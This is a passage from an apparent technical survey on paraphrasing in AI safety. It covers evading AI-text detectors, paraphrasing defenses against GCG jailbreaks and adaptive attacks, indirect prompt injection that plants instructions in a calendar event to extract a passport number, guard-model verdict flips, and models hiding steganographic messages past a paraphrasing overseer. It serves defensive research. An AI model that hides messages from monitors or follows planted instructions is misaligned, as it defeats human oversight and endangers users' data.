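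The method depends on the provider to keep logs of what its users received, run the search and let outsiders use it. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's logs would need about five terabytes a month, so storage is the smallest difficulty. Privacy is a harder problem, because anyone who can search the logs can test guesses about what the model wrote for other people. The method also fails for models that people run on their own computers, where no provider sees the output. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, reports that five rounds of rewording can cut the method's accuracy by 75%, though it is unclear whether the reworded texts kept their meaning.

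A match with a provider's stored outputs doesn't show who had the ideas. If a student pastes in an essay and asks for better grammar, the provider stores the corrected essay, and the student's own work will match it. To tell this case from cheating, the provider would also have to search what users typed in.

### Detection rates in 2026

Recent evaluations disagree about how much rewording still affects detection, mostly because they use different paraphrasers. Shill and Nandi applied DIPPER once to texts from 11 older models. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small open models write about given topics and then reword their own texts. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models write reviews of scientific papers and ran them through a commercial tool designed to defeat detectors.

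| Study | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts detected before rewording | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | 1% | 74% | 68% |
| Shill and Nandi | Fast-DetectGPT | 1% | 69% | 59% |
| Perrone and Romano | Binoculars | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Perrone and Romano | Fast-DetectGPT | 1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| Perrone and Romano | RADAR | 1% | 66.8% | 64.6% |
| Saha and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |
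| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 44.6% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 1% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

An ordinary paraphrase now lowers the better detectors' scores by about 6 to 13 percentage points, far less than in 2023. When the text is reworded by a tool built for evasion, Fast-DetectGPT detects none of it. Pangram detected 44.6% of the reworded reviews and labeled another 48.2% "Mixed", so it holds up better than the first figure suggests. But commercial detectors don't always do this well. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers and found that they missed over 96% of AI rewrites that had also been run through an evasion tool.

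Older detectors can also miss most AI text that newer models have reworded. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had AI models rewrite prose from US federal agencies in a stereotypical AI style, then had another model reword the result to sound human. At a false-positive rate of 5%, four older detectors identified between 5% and 20% of the reworded texts. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, identified 57% when asked who had produced the text. However, Wang and colleagues used the test texts themselves to set the threshold for the 5% rate, which real users can't do. At its default threshold, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

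Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on the 38 passages that 2026 models had rewritten, even before the final rewording. They tended to rate the AI version as more human than the original. Wang and colleagues ruled out differences in line breaks but don't know the cause. Their instructions called for abstract, hedged prose, which may have affected the scores.

Evasion tools also damage the text. In the same study, 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the documents that contained any. These figures come from an automatic checker, and some of its findings were wrong.

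AUROC, which the previous section called AUC, can rise when detection gets worse. In Shill and Nandi's test, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. DIPPER made the AI texts' scores more alike, so more of them scored higher than a typical human text but fewer exceeded the strict threshold. These results also compare reworded AI text with untouched human text. When Shill and Nandi translated both kinds into another language and back, RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts, and its AUROC was 0.554, little better than guessing.

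### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that how much AI writing differs from human writing limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference by the total variation distance (TV). For any set of possible texts, the probability that an AI text falls in the set may differ from the probability that a human text does, and TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

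A detector with a fixed threshold flags one such set. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, both running from 0 to 1. The best possible curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The only area it misses is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

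AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same TV allows a detection rate of at most 21%. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people, and an attacker can shrink it on purpose by rewording. The theorem doesn't give TV's current size, but measured results allow a rough estimate, because a detector can only reach a high AUROC if TV is large. Solving the formula for TV gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.990 on direct AI text in Perrone and Romano's test implies a TV of at least 0.86. Jev's 0.864 on Wang and colleagues' reworded texts implies at least 0.48. Binoculars scored only 0.654 on those same texts, so it missed a difference that existed,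 and the poor results in that test come at least partly from the detectors rather than the limit.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the two methods that need a provider's help. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can make TV large by design. Krishna and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't apply to a search of stored outputs, because the quality of a text doesn't affect whether it is in the store. That seems right, since a person is very unlikely to write one of the stored texts by chance, however human those texts sound.

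### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic for a detector that sees several texts from one source. The relevant total variation (TV) distance is then between collections of human texts and collections of AI texts. This distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts grows, provided the distributions of single human and AI texts differ at all.

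Suppose AI and human posts differ only in how often they use one phrase, which appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human ones. For a single post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, so AUROC can't exceed 0.68. With 25 independent posts from one account, a detector that checks whether most of them contain the phrase will be right about 85% of the time for either kind of author. TV rises to 0.69 and the AUROC limit to 0.95. With 101 posts, TV is about 0.96.

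This helps a platform looking for automated accounts more than a teacher with one essay. The sentences of an essay can also be treated as samples, and length helps here as it does with watermarks. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. But sentences by one author are not independent samples, and knowing that the total variation distance is large isn't enough to build a detector that exploits it.

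How often a detector wrongly flags much of a paper depends on whether its errors on different passages are independent. The position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions for heavy AI use, which it measured by the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram wrongly labels about 3% of AI-polished human reviews as AI. Most of those reviews were about one passage long, so 3% is roughly the error rate per passage. If errors were independent, the chance of 10 or more wrongly flagged passages in a 20-passage paper would be less than one in ten billion. But if an author's style triggers the errors, they may occur on every page. Saha and colleagues had no evidence on whether the errors are independent. The organizers also used other checks, including authors' declarations.

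### People whom detectors wrongly accuse

Detectors can flag text written entirely by people. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers with versions corrected by professional editors. (One of the three works for the editing company.) On documents from before ChatGPT became widespread, 13 detectors at their standard settings flagged between 0% and 100% of the originals, depending on the detector. Human editing raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, but this may be weak evidence of accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found that its official threshold also missed nearly all the AI text in their trial data.

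The concern about second-language writers goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes. Seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The flagged TOEFL essays used more predictable language. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though an AI had now reworded them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more.

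Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, answered that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports this reply, mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors make similar mistakes about autistic writers. It also points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, so the accused person has nothing specific to rebut.

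Many people now ask an AI model to polish or translate their writing, and several scientific conferences let reviewers use AI for grammar and paraphrasing but not for content. Saha and colleagues had models polish reviews from 2017 or earlier, with instructions to preserve the content. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the results "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so if every reviewer had polished this way, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

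Translation can also cause human writing to be labeled as AI-written. Saha and colleagues translated human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, to simulate reviews first written in another language. Pangram labeled at least 1% of them "AI" for every combination of language and translation program, and 4.5% for one. Corrections by Grammarly, a writing assistant, were safer. Of 100 corrected reviews, Pangram labeled none "AI" and 11 "Mixed".

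Putting a polished review through an evasion tool can make it much more likely to be labeled "AI". GPTZero gave that label to 3.0% of polished reviews before the tool was used and 65.6% afterward. It also labeled 86.7% of fully AI-written reviews "AI" after the same treatment, so it seems to respond mainly to the tool. If a conference received equal numbers of both kinds of treated reviews, about 43% of those GPTZero flagged would have human content.

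### What to call a reworded human text

Perrone and Romano separate where a text's content comes from and who chose its final wording. A human essay that an AI has reworded has human content and AI wording. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% of such texts and Binoculars 15.1%, far below their rates for reworded AI texts. If a school bans any use of AI, these detectors miss most violations. If it bans only AI-written content, they accuse between a seventh and a third of the students who followed the rule. (The models changed the human texts more than they changed their own, so the difference in content may not be the whole reason for the gap.)

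Using more than two labels helps to some extent. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) proposes four classes and distinguishes light, sentence-by-sentence rewriting from freer restructuring. But the label a mixed text gets still depends on the detector. Based on Saha and colleagues' figures, Pangram labeled about 75% of the polished reviews "Human" and 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labeled about 10% "Human" and 86% "Mixed".

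Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, argue that labeling a text "AI-written" has to follow from a stated policy. They had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change and every request to an AI model. On average, about half of the tokens in a finished text came from AI, and the text switched between human and AI passages more than 20 times. Under one policy, a text counts as AI-written if at least half of its tokens came from AI. By that standard, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the mostly human texts and Pangram 15.5%. Another policy applies to each sentence and allows AI sentences only if the writer had asked for language polishing. GPTZero flagged 54% of the sentences permitted under this policy and Pangram 60%. The detectors had only the finished text, not the writer's requests.

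Most polished texts can fairly be described as human content in AI wording, and an overseer who allows polishing should treat them as human. But Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new criticisms to a review while polishing it, especially when the reviewer attached the paper or forgot to tell the model to preserve the content. The reviewer may have intended only to fix the grammar. Identifying what the model added requires comparing the result with the reviewer's draft.

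## Rewording prompts before a model or safety filter reads them

A developer can also have a second model paraphrase the user's prompt, so that the main model or its safety filter reads only the paraphrase. The main purpose is to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Paraphrasing works well against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters, but is much less reliable against harmful requests in ordinary language.

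### Strings that depend on exact tokens

Some jailbreaks consist of a plain harmful request followed by a string of odd words and punctuation. Attackers find these strings with search programs, the best known of which is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). A string's effect on the model depends on its particular tokens, so a slightly different string usually does nothing. Because the string has no meaning to preserve, a paraphraser tends to leave it out. The harmful request remains, but the model can now refuse it as it normally would.

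Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on three small models of the time in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used GCG strings of 20 tokens and had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Request alone | Request with GCG string | The same, reworded |
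|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, rewording removed almost all of the string's effect. Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request anyway, so removing the string made little difference. The small drop to 88% occurred because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

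Rewording also lowered performance on the harmless, everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that part of the loss came when ChatGPT answered the prompt instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

### SmoothLLM's copies and votes

Random typing errors can break an optimized string as well as a paraphrase can. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that changing 10% of a GCG string's characters cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. A defender doesn't know where in a prompt such a string is, or whether there is one, so their method changes characters throughout the prompt:

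1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, pick a fixed percentage of the characters at random and replace them with random ones. (Other versions insert characters or replace one continuous block.)
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Have a judge program decide whether each answer is harmful.
5. Take a vote. The prompt counts as a jailbreak if more than half of the answers are harmful.
6. Return one of the answers that agree with the vote, chosen at random.

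Because of the last step, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer when most of the answers are harmful. A developer who trusts the judge program could make SmoothLLM refuse instead.

Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If *N* is odd, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With α = 0.8, five copies stop the attack 94% of the time and eleven copies about 99%. But voting also amplifies failure. With α = 0.2, five copies stop it only 6% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. A harmful request in plain English usually stays readable with a few typing errors in it, so α may well be low for a jailbreak that relies on persuasion or a fictional setting.

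### The Purple Problem

The tests so far used attacks designed for a model without a paraphraser. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the defense and plans for it. Jain and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker with full access to the paraphraser's parameters could get an optimized string through it intact, but they expected this to be harder without that access.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word, even when a user asks what color red and blue make. The training worked on ordinary questions, but GCG strings defeated it almost every time. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, the defense succeeded against those strings in 99.6% to 100% of cases.

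The researchers then attacked the combined system, using their knowledge of the paraphraser. The defense's success rate fell from 100% to 37.5% on Vicuna, from 100% to 10.2% on a version of Llama, and from 99.6% to 17.9% on Llama 2 Chat. They had full access to these three models but not to the parameters of ChatGPT, the paraphraser, so an attacker doesn't need the access that Jain and colleagues thought would matter. However, "purple" is a harmless word, so ChatGPT had no reason to refuse. A paraphraser that refuses dangerous requests might do better in a real case.

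A program that checks the answers for "purple" solves this problem completely, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking outputs. But real harm is harder to define. When they used one benchmark's harm classifier as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

### Results on newer models

In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defenses on newer small models. They ran nine published attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 harmful instructions for each attack. GCG, the attack that made paraphrasing look useful in 2023, never succeeded against this model, even without a defense. Across all nine attacks, 34% of attempts succeeded without a defense, 20% with SmoothLLM, and 0.67% (three of 450) with a paraphraser. The only defense that stopped more attempts than the paraphraser also refused every harmless prompt in a separate test.

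The low figure for paraphrasing is surprising because several of the attacks use fluent language. Paraphrasing cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 0% and TAP's from 40% to 2%, though neither attack was designed to get past a paraphraser. These programs often surround a request with an elaborate story or justification. A paraphraser may condense the prompt to the request itself, which the model then refuses, or may refuse to restate it at all.

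The results were much worse on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts without any jailbreak. The usefulness score combines ratings of the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to the harmless prompts.

| Model and defense | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, none | 3.7% | 2.4% | 76% | 72 s |
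| Qwen3.5-4B, paraphraser | 10.4% | 18.8% | 48% | 131 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM | 11.5% | 10.0% | 60% | 825 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 2.5% | 8.0% | 76% | 14 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphraser | 6.5% | 33.2% | 47% | 41 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 10.0% | 67% | 59 s |

The paraphraser made both models more likely to answer harmful prompts and more likely to refuse harmless ones. Paraphrasing can replace a blunt word with a milder one that the model doesn't recognize as a warning sign, or drop the word that made a request innocent. For example, if "How do I kill a Python process?" loses the word "process", it becomes a question about killing a snake. For a service whose users rarely attempt a jailbreak, paraphrasing every prompt could easily do more harm than good.

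### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

An AI *agent*, a model that can use tools such as email or a command line, reads text that other people wrote. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in that text, for example by sending an email that tells the agent to forward the user's private data. As a defense, the developer can have a paraphraser reword everything the agent retrieves while leaving the user's own request unchanged.

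Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested rewording prompts at Google DeepMind. The attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to try to make Gemini 2.0 reveal the user's passport number. Of the three programs that wrote the instructions, Beam Search adds a string of odd tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write only fluent text. The table gives the success rate of each program's best attempt.

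| Program | No defense | Paraphraser added afterward | Attack designed against the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Two of the programs did worse when they searched with the paraphraser in place. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give a search program poor feedback without making the model much safer. A real attacker can use whichever version works better, so the relevant rates are 17.6%, 53.0% and 95.2%.

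TAP succeeds because a faithful rewording keeps the text's meaning, including an instruction to send a passport number. On the older Gemini 1.5 models, paraphrasing cut the success of Beam Search and Actor Critic to 1% or less, but TAP still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. Because results differ between versions, developers have to repeat the test for each new model.

A different kind of check did much better on Gemini 2.0. A separate model saw only the user's request and the action Gemini proposed, and judged whether the action plausibly followed from the request. This model never reads the planted text, so the wording of that text doesn't matter. Even adaptive attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

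In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about command-line agents. They tested defenses on five models, using tasks and attacks for which the attack success rate was unusually high, at 58.2% without a defense. Paraphrasing lowered the rate to 41.9%, labels marking where each piece of text came from lowered it to 25.7%, and an explicit warning not to follow instructions found in files lowered it to 14.3%. For two of the five models, paraphrasing raised the rate, by 2.5 and 4.9 percentage points. Each model faced at most 200 combinations of task and attack, so chance could explain these increases, but paraphrasing clearly didn't protect those two models much.

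Rewording the user's query is even less useful. Some systems search a collection of documents before answering, and an attacker can write a document to match a likely query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested whether five rewordings of each query would keep such documents out of the top five results. The rewordings usually reduced the attacker's success by less than 10%. A document about the right topic matches the query however it is worded. When the attacker prepared for rewordings, the planted document reached the top five for 79.1% of queries in one collection, compared with 69.8% without a defense.

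### Failed rewrites, delay and lost evidence

Since a faithful paraphraser keeps planted instructions, some developers use a rewriter that removes them. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of command-line agents, describes one such system, Soft Instruction Control. It adds a harmless test instruction, "I instruct you to clean the windows", to each retrieved text and asks a model to strip out all instructions. If the test instruction remains, the rewrite has failed and the agent stops. Otherwise, another model checks the rewritten text, and the agent stops if that model finds an instruction.

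This design is *fail-closed*, meaning that nothing gets through when a check fails. A *fail-open* system would pass on the original text, so an attacker would only have to make the rewriter fail. But a fail-closed system lets anyone who can plant a suspicious sentence in a web page or email stop the agent's work. *CommandSans* (2025) similarly objects to blocking because a single suspicious passage can halt the whole task. Its method uses a small classifier to find and delete instructions in the text, and the agent carries on with the rest. The agent then depends on the classifier to find every instruction.

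An ordinary paraphraser can also block a request by accident. If it refuses to restate a prompt, the main model receives the refusal instead of the request. This adds some protection, as with Alpaca. Shi and colleagues point out that it becomes a problem if the paraphraser has stricter rules than the main model, since users then can't get answers the main model would have given.

Rewording also adds a delay that is hard to avoid, because the paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start. A classifier can run while the main model writes its answer, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags a problem. A smaller paraphraser would be faster, but it would probably lose more detail.

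How much detail matters depends on the task. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini summarized 1,000 reworded spam emails, but a summary leaves out most details anyway. They expect more damage to long or complicated prompts. Any rewording defeats the purpose of some requests, such as proofreading, where the model needs to see the original mistakes.

A paraphraser can also destroy evidence of an attack. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that flags text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and it caught nearly all of the GCG strings. If the paraphraser had run first, the filter would have received only fluent sentences, and the overseer would not have learned that anyone was attacking the system. The same could happen with a phrase that triggers behavior an attacker has secretly trained into the model.

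The solution is to run the filter on the original text and keep a copy of it. Jain and colleagues suggest rewording only the prompts that the filter flags. Their filter flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts, depending on the version, which is too many to block. If those prompts lose 10% of their quality when reworded, the average loss over all harmless prompts is less than 1%. But this only helps against attacks that contain odd strings. When Shi and colleagues set a similar filter to flag 1% of harmless text, it caught 69% to 75% of Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 but none of the fluent attacks.

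*SPILLWAY* (2026), a defense for agents, also separates the two steps. It indexes each retrieved text before rewriting it, then removes passages such as forged user messages or claims that a supplier's bank account has changed. It keeps the removed passages for later checks.

### Filters that change their verdict

Many safety filters are *guard models*, which read a prompt or an answer and give it a safety score. That score may change when the same content is reworded.

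Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured this for six open guard models that score answers. One of them gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98, or safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, or unsafe. The same procedure can test a filter for requests:

1. Have a language model write several rewordings of each text.
2. Discard any that changed the meaning.
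3. Run the filter on the original and all remaining versions.
4. Count the texts for which at least one rewording changes the verdict. Their share of all the texts is the *label flip rate*.

Rewording changed the verdict for less than 1% of answers that a guard model was confident were safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it was confident were unsafe. Many of the figures for unsafe answers are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so there were probably few such answers. Still, changes from unsafe to safe are more worrying than the reverse, because they let through text that would have been blocked.

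The flip rate also depends on the number of rewordings. If each has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the rate is 23% with five rewordings and 54% with fifteen. Two filters' flip rates are therefore comparable only if both filters are tested on the same set. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) generated five rewordings of each of 60 attack prompts and fixed the set before measuring anything, so that nobody could adjust it to the results.

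Some flips are correct because the rewording changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to discard such rewordings, but it evidently missed some. Their examples include "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access," which are different orders. A clearer wording can also change a wrong verdict to a right one. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which measures how retrieved documents affect a filter's verdicts, therefore counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. Unlike the plain flip rate, this requires knowing the right verdict for each text.

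Developers can use the same sets of rewordings to train the filter. Pinneri and Louizos computed one target score for each set and trained the guard model to give every version a score close to it. When the high scores in a set were spread out, they used the 25th percentile as the target, because a few rewordings that wrongly look safe can raise the average. For example, if five versions of an unsafe answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is 0.37 but the 25th percentile is 0.12. When the low scores were spread out, they used the 75th percentile, which is riskier because the low scores may be the correct ones.

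Training on averages made the filters consistent but slightly less accurate, because they labeled more text as safe. With the adjusted targets, the flip rate of the larger Llama Guard model fell from 45% to 25%, and its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The smaller ShieldGemma model had the lowest flip rate after training, 6.5%, but was right only 49% of the time. A filter can be consistently wrong, so the flip rate is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

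The benefit carried over only partly to styles missing from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six models changed their verdicts on unsafe answers less often than before, but three changed their verdicts on safe answers more often.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test of rewordings designed to fool a safety filter. The filter's first stage compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks. A language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less similar to that collection. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the first stage, but only 3.3% got past the next one, and 1.4% made the target model misbehave. The original prompts made it misbehave more often, 4.9% of the time, perhaps because the substitutions damaged what made the prompts work. But the rewording program was guided only by the first stage's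 similarity score. An attacker who can see whether a prompt gets through the whole system could search for rewordings that pass every stage and still work.

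## Removing hidden messages from a model's output

The overseer can have a paraphraser reword a model's finished output before a user or another AI system reads it. This is meant to destroy any hidden message, whether or not anyone suspects one. The paraphraser plays the active warden in the prisoners' problem. It has to remove nearly all of a hidden message while keeping nearly all of the honest content.

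### A test with random messages

Roger and Greenblatt measured both by hiding messages on purpose. Their test has four steps:

1. An encoder gets a question and a random string of bits. It answers the question and hides the string in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding scheme reads the rewrite and tries to recover the string.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

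The string is random so that the decoder can't work it out from the question. Without the quality scores, an encoder could hide a great deal of information in gibberish, and a paraphraser could remove every message by returning no text.

The questions were 256 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 math problems. The researchers tried six hiding schemes. They adapted two from watermarks and built the other four by telling a model what to hide and, in most cases, how to hide it. The encoders were programs that could call a language model as often as they needed and share secret settings with the decoder. Models of the time could hardly have done all this unaided, so the test may overestimate what a model can hide. It may also underestimate what future models can hide, since they could discover schemes that no researcher has thought of.

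Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn to pass on hidden messages but rarely learn to reason inside innocent-looking text. Roger and Greenblatt worry most about hidden reasoning, but these results suggest that hidden messages are probably the more immediate threat.

In most of the tests, GPT-3.5 paraphrased text written by GPT-4, a stronger model. The overseer has to trust the paraphraser, and a model too weak to read the hidden message can't deliberately preserve it. Rewording an answer is also easier than writing one, so a weaker model may do it well enough.

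Roger and Greenblatt assume that the developer builds the paraphraser after the main model's training is over, so the model can't have learned to get around it. This assumption matters even without further training. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that adding a paraphraser cut the accuracy of an established hidden channel between two models from 98.8% to 45%. But three pairs of models that had worked with the paraphraser from the start reached 75% to 87.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

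### From correct guesses to bits

The decoder recovers some messages perfectly and gets others wrong. To turn this into channel capacity, let *n* be the length of the message in bits and *f* the share of messages that the decoder recovers without any error. Roger and Greenblatt's estimate is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

The receiver starts with 2ⁿ equally likely messages, which is *n* bits of uncertainty. The two terms after *n* are the uncertainty that remains after the decoder guesses. The guess is right with probability *f*. If it is wrong, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages as equally likely.

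Suppose there are 16 possible messages, so *n* = 4, and the decoder gets half of them right. Then

*C* = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5) = 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits.

Half of the messages arrive, but the receiver gets only about a quarter of the bits because it can't tell which guesses are right. If it knew which messages had been lost, it would get two bits on average.

For long messages, the capacity is close to *fn*. Four of the schemes in the test can be compared by capacity even though their messages differ in length. For example, a scheme that sends 30 bits and succeeds 5% of the time has a capacity of about 1.2 bits, slightly more than the four-bit scheme that succeeds half the time.

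The formula scores a nearly correct guess the same as any other wrong guess. If every wrong guess in the four-bit example has exactly one wrong bit, the receiver has only four alternatives to consider instead of 15, and the true capacity is 2 bits, almost twice the estimate. Roger and Greenblatt reached the same conclusions with two other estimates, one of which counts the wrong bits in each guess.

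### Three bits per kilobyte

Several schemes carried multiple bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, and only the schemes that lowered quality the most got more than 1 bit through. The shortest answers averaged about 750 characters, so 2 bits per answer is at most about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt round this to 3 and conclude that hiding more would be very difficult for a model if the paraphraser sees the question and the developer penalizes abnormal answers.

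A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters, or 170 words, so at 3 bits per kilobyte a short answer can carry very little. But a 100-kilobyte reasoning trace, about 17,000 words, could still carry about 300 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key or about 60 letters of plain text. To use this capacity, the sender would have to spread the message over the whole trace with enough repetition to correct the errors.

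Much less hidden information can be enough to change what a model does. In another of Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, GPT-3.5 had to give political answers that matched the user's views. It could infer those views only by working out which election the user's biography referred to. The researchers trained it to encode the election year in its choice among 18 opening sentences, which can carry at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. The share of matching answers rose from 54% to 80%. Opening sentences chosen at random didn't help, so the gain came from the encoded information. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a message of this size would take about 1.4 kilobytes of paraphrased text, less than a page.

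Other hiding schemes may also do better than these six. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, applied the same formula to a scheme whose signal lies closer to meaning than to wording. The scheme carried about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 afterward. The test used only 300 short texts, and one family of models did the hiding, paraphrasing and decoding, so the paraphraser was not weaker than the sender. Still, the result suggests that the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to a particular set of schemes and is not a general limit.

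### Plain and context-aware paraphrasing

Roger and Greenblatt compared two instructions to the paraphraser. The plain instruction is to change the text's format and phrasing while keeping all its information. The context-aware instruction includes the question, and the paraphraser is told to keep only the information relevant to answering it.

One of the hiding schemes shows why it helps to give the paraphraser the question. The scheme opened every answer with a made-up age for the chatbot, and the number encoded the hidden message. A plain paraphraser should keep the age because it is part of the text's meaning, but a context-aware paraphraser can drop it because the question didn't ask for it. Knowing the question therefore lets a paraphraser remove some signals carried by the text's meaning, but only by not preserving that meaning in full.

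A context-aware paraphraser might ignore the text and answer the question itself. This would remove the hidden message but waste the stronger model's work. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's solutions to math problems. The paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over solutions GPT-3.5 wrote alone. They also scored better than solutions GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser was using the reasoning as well as the result.

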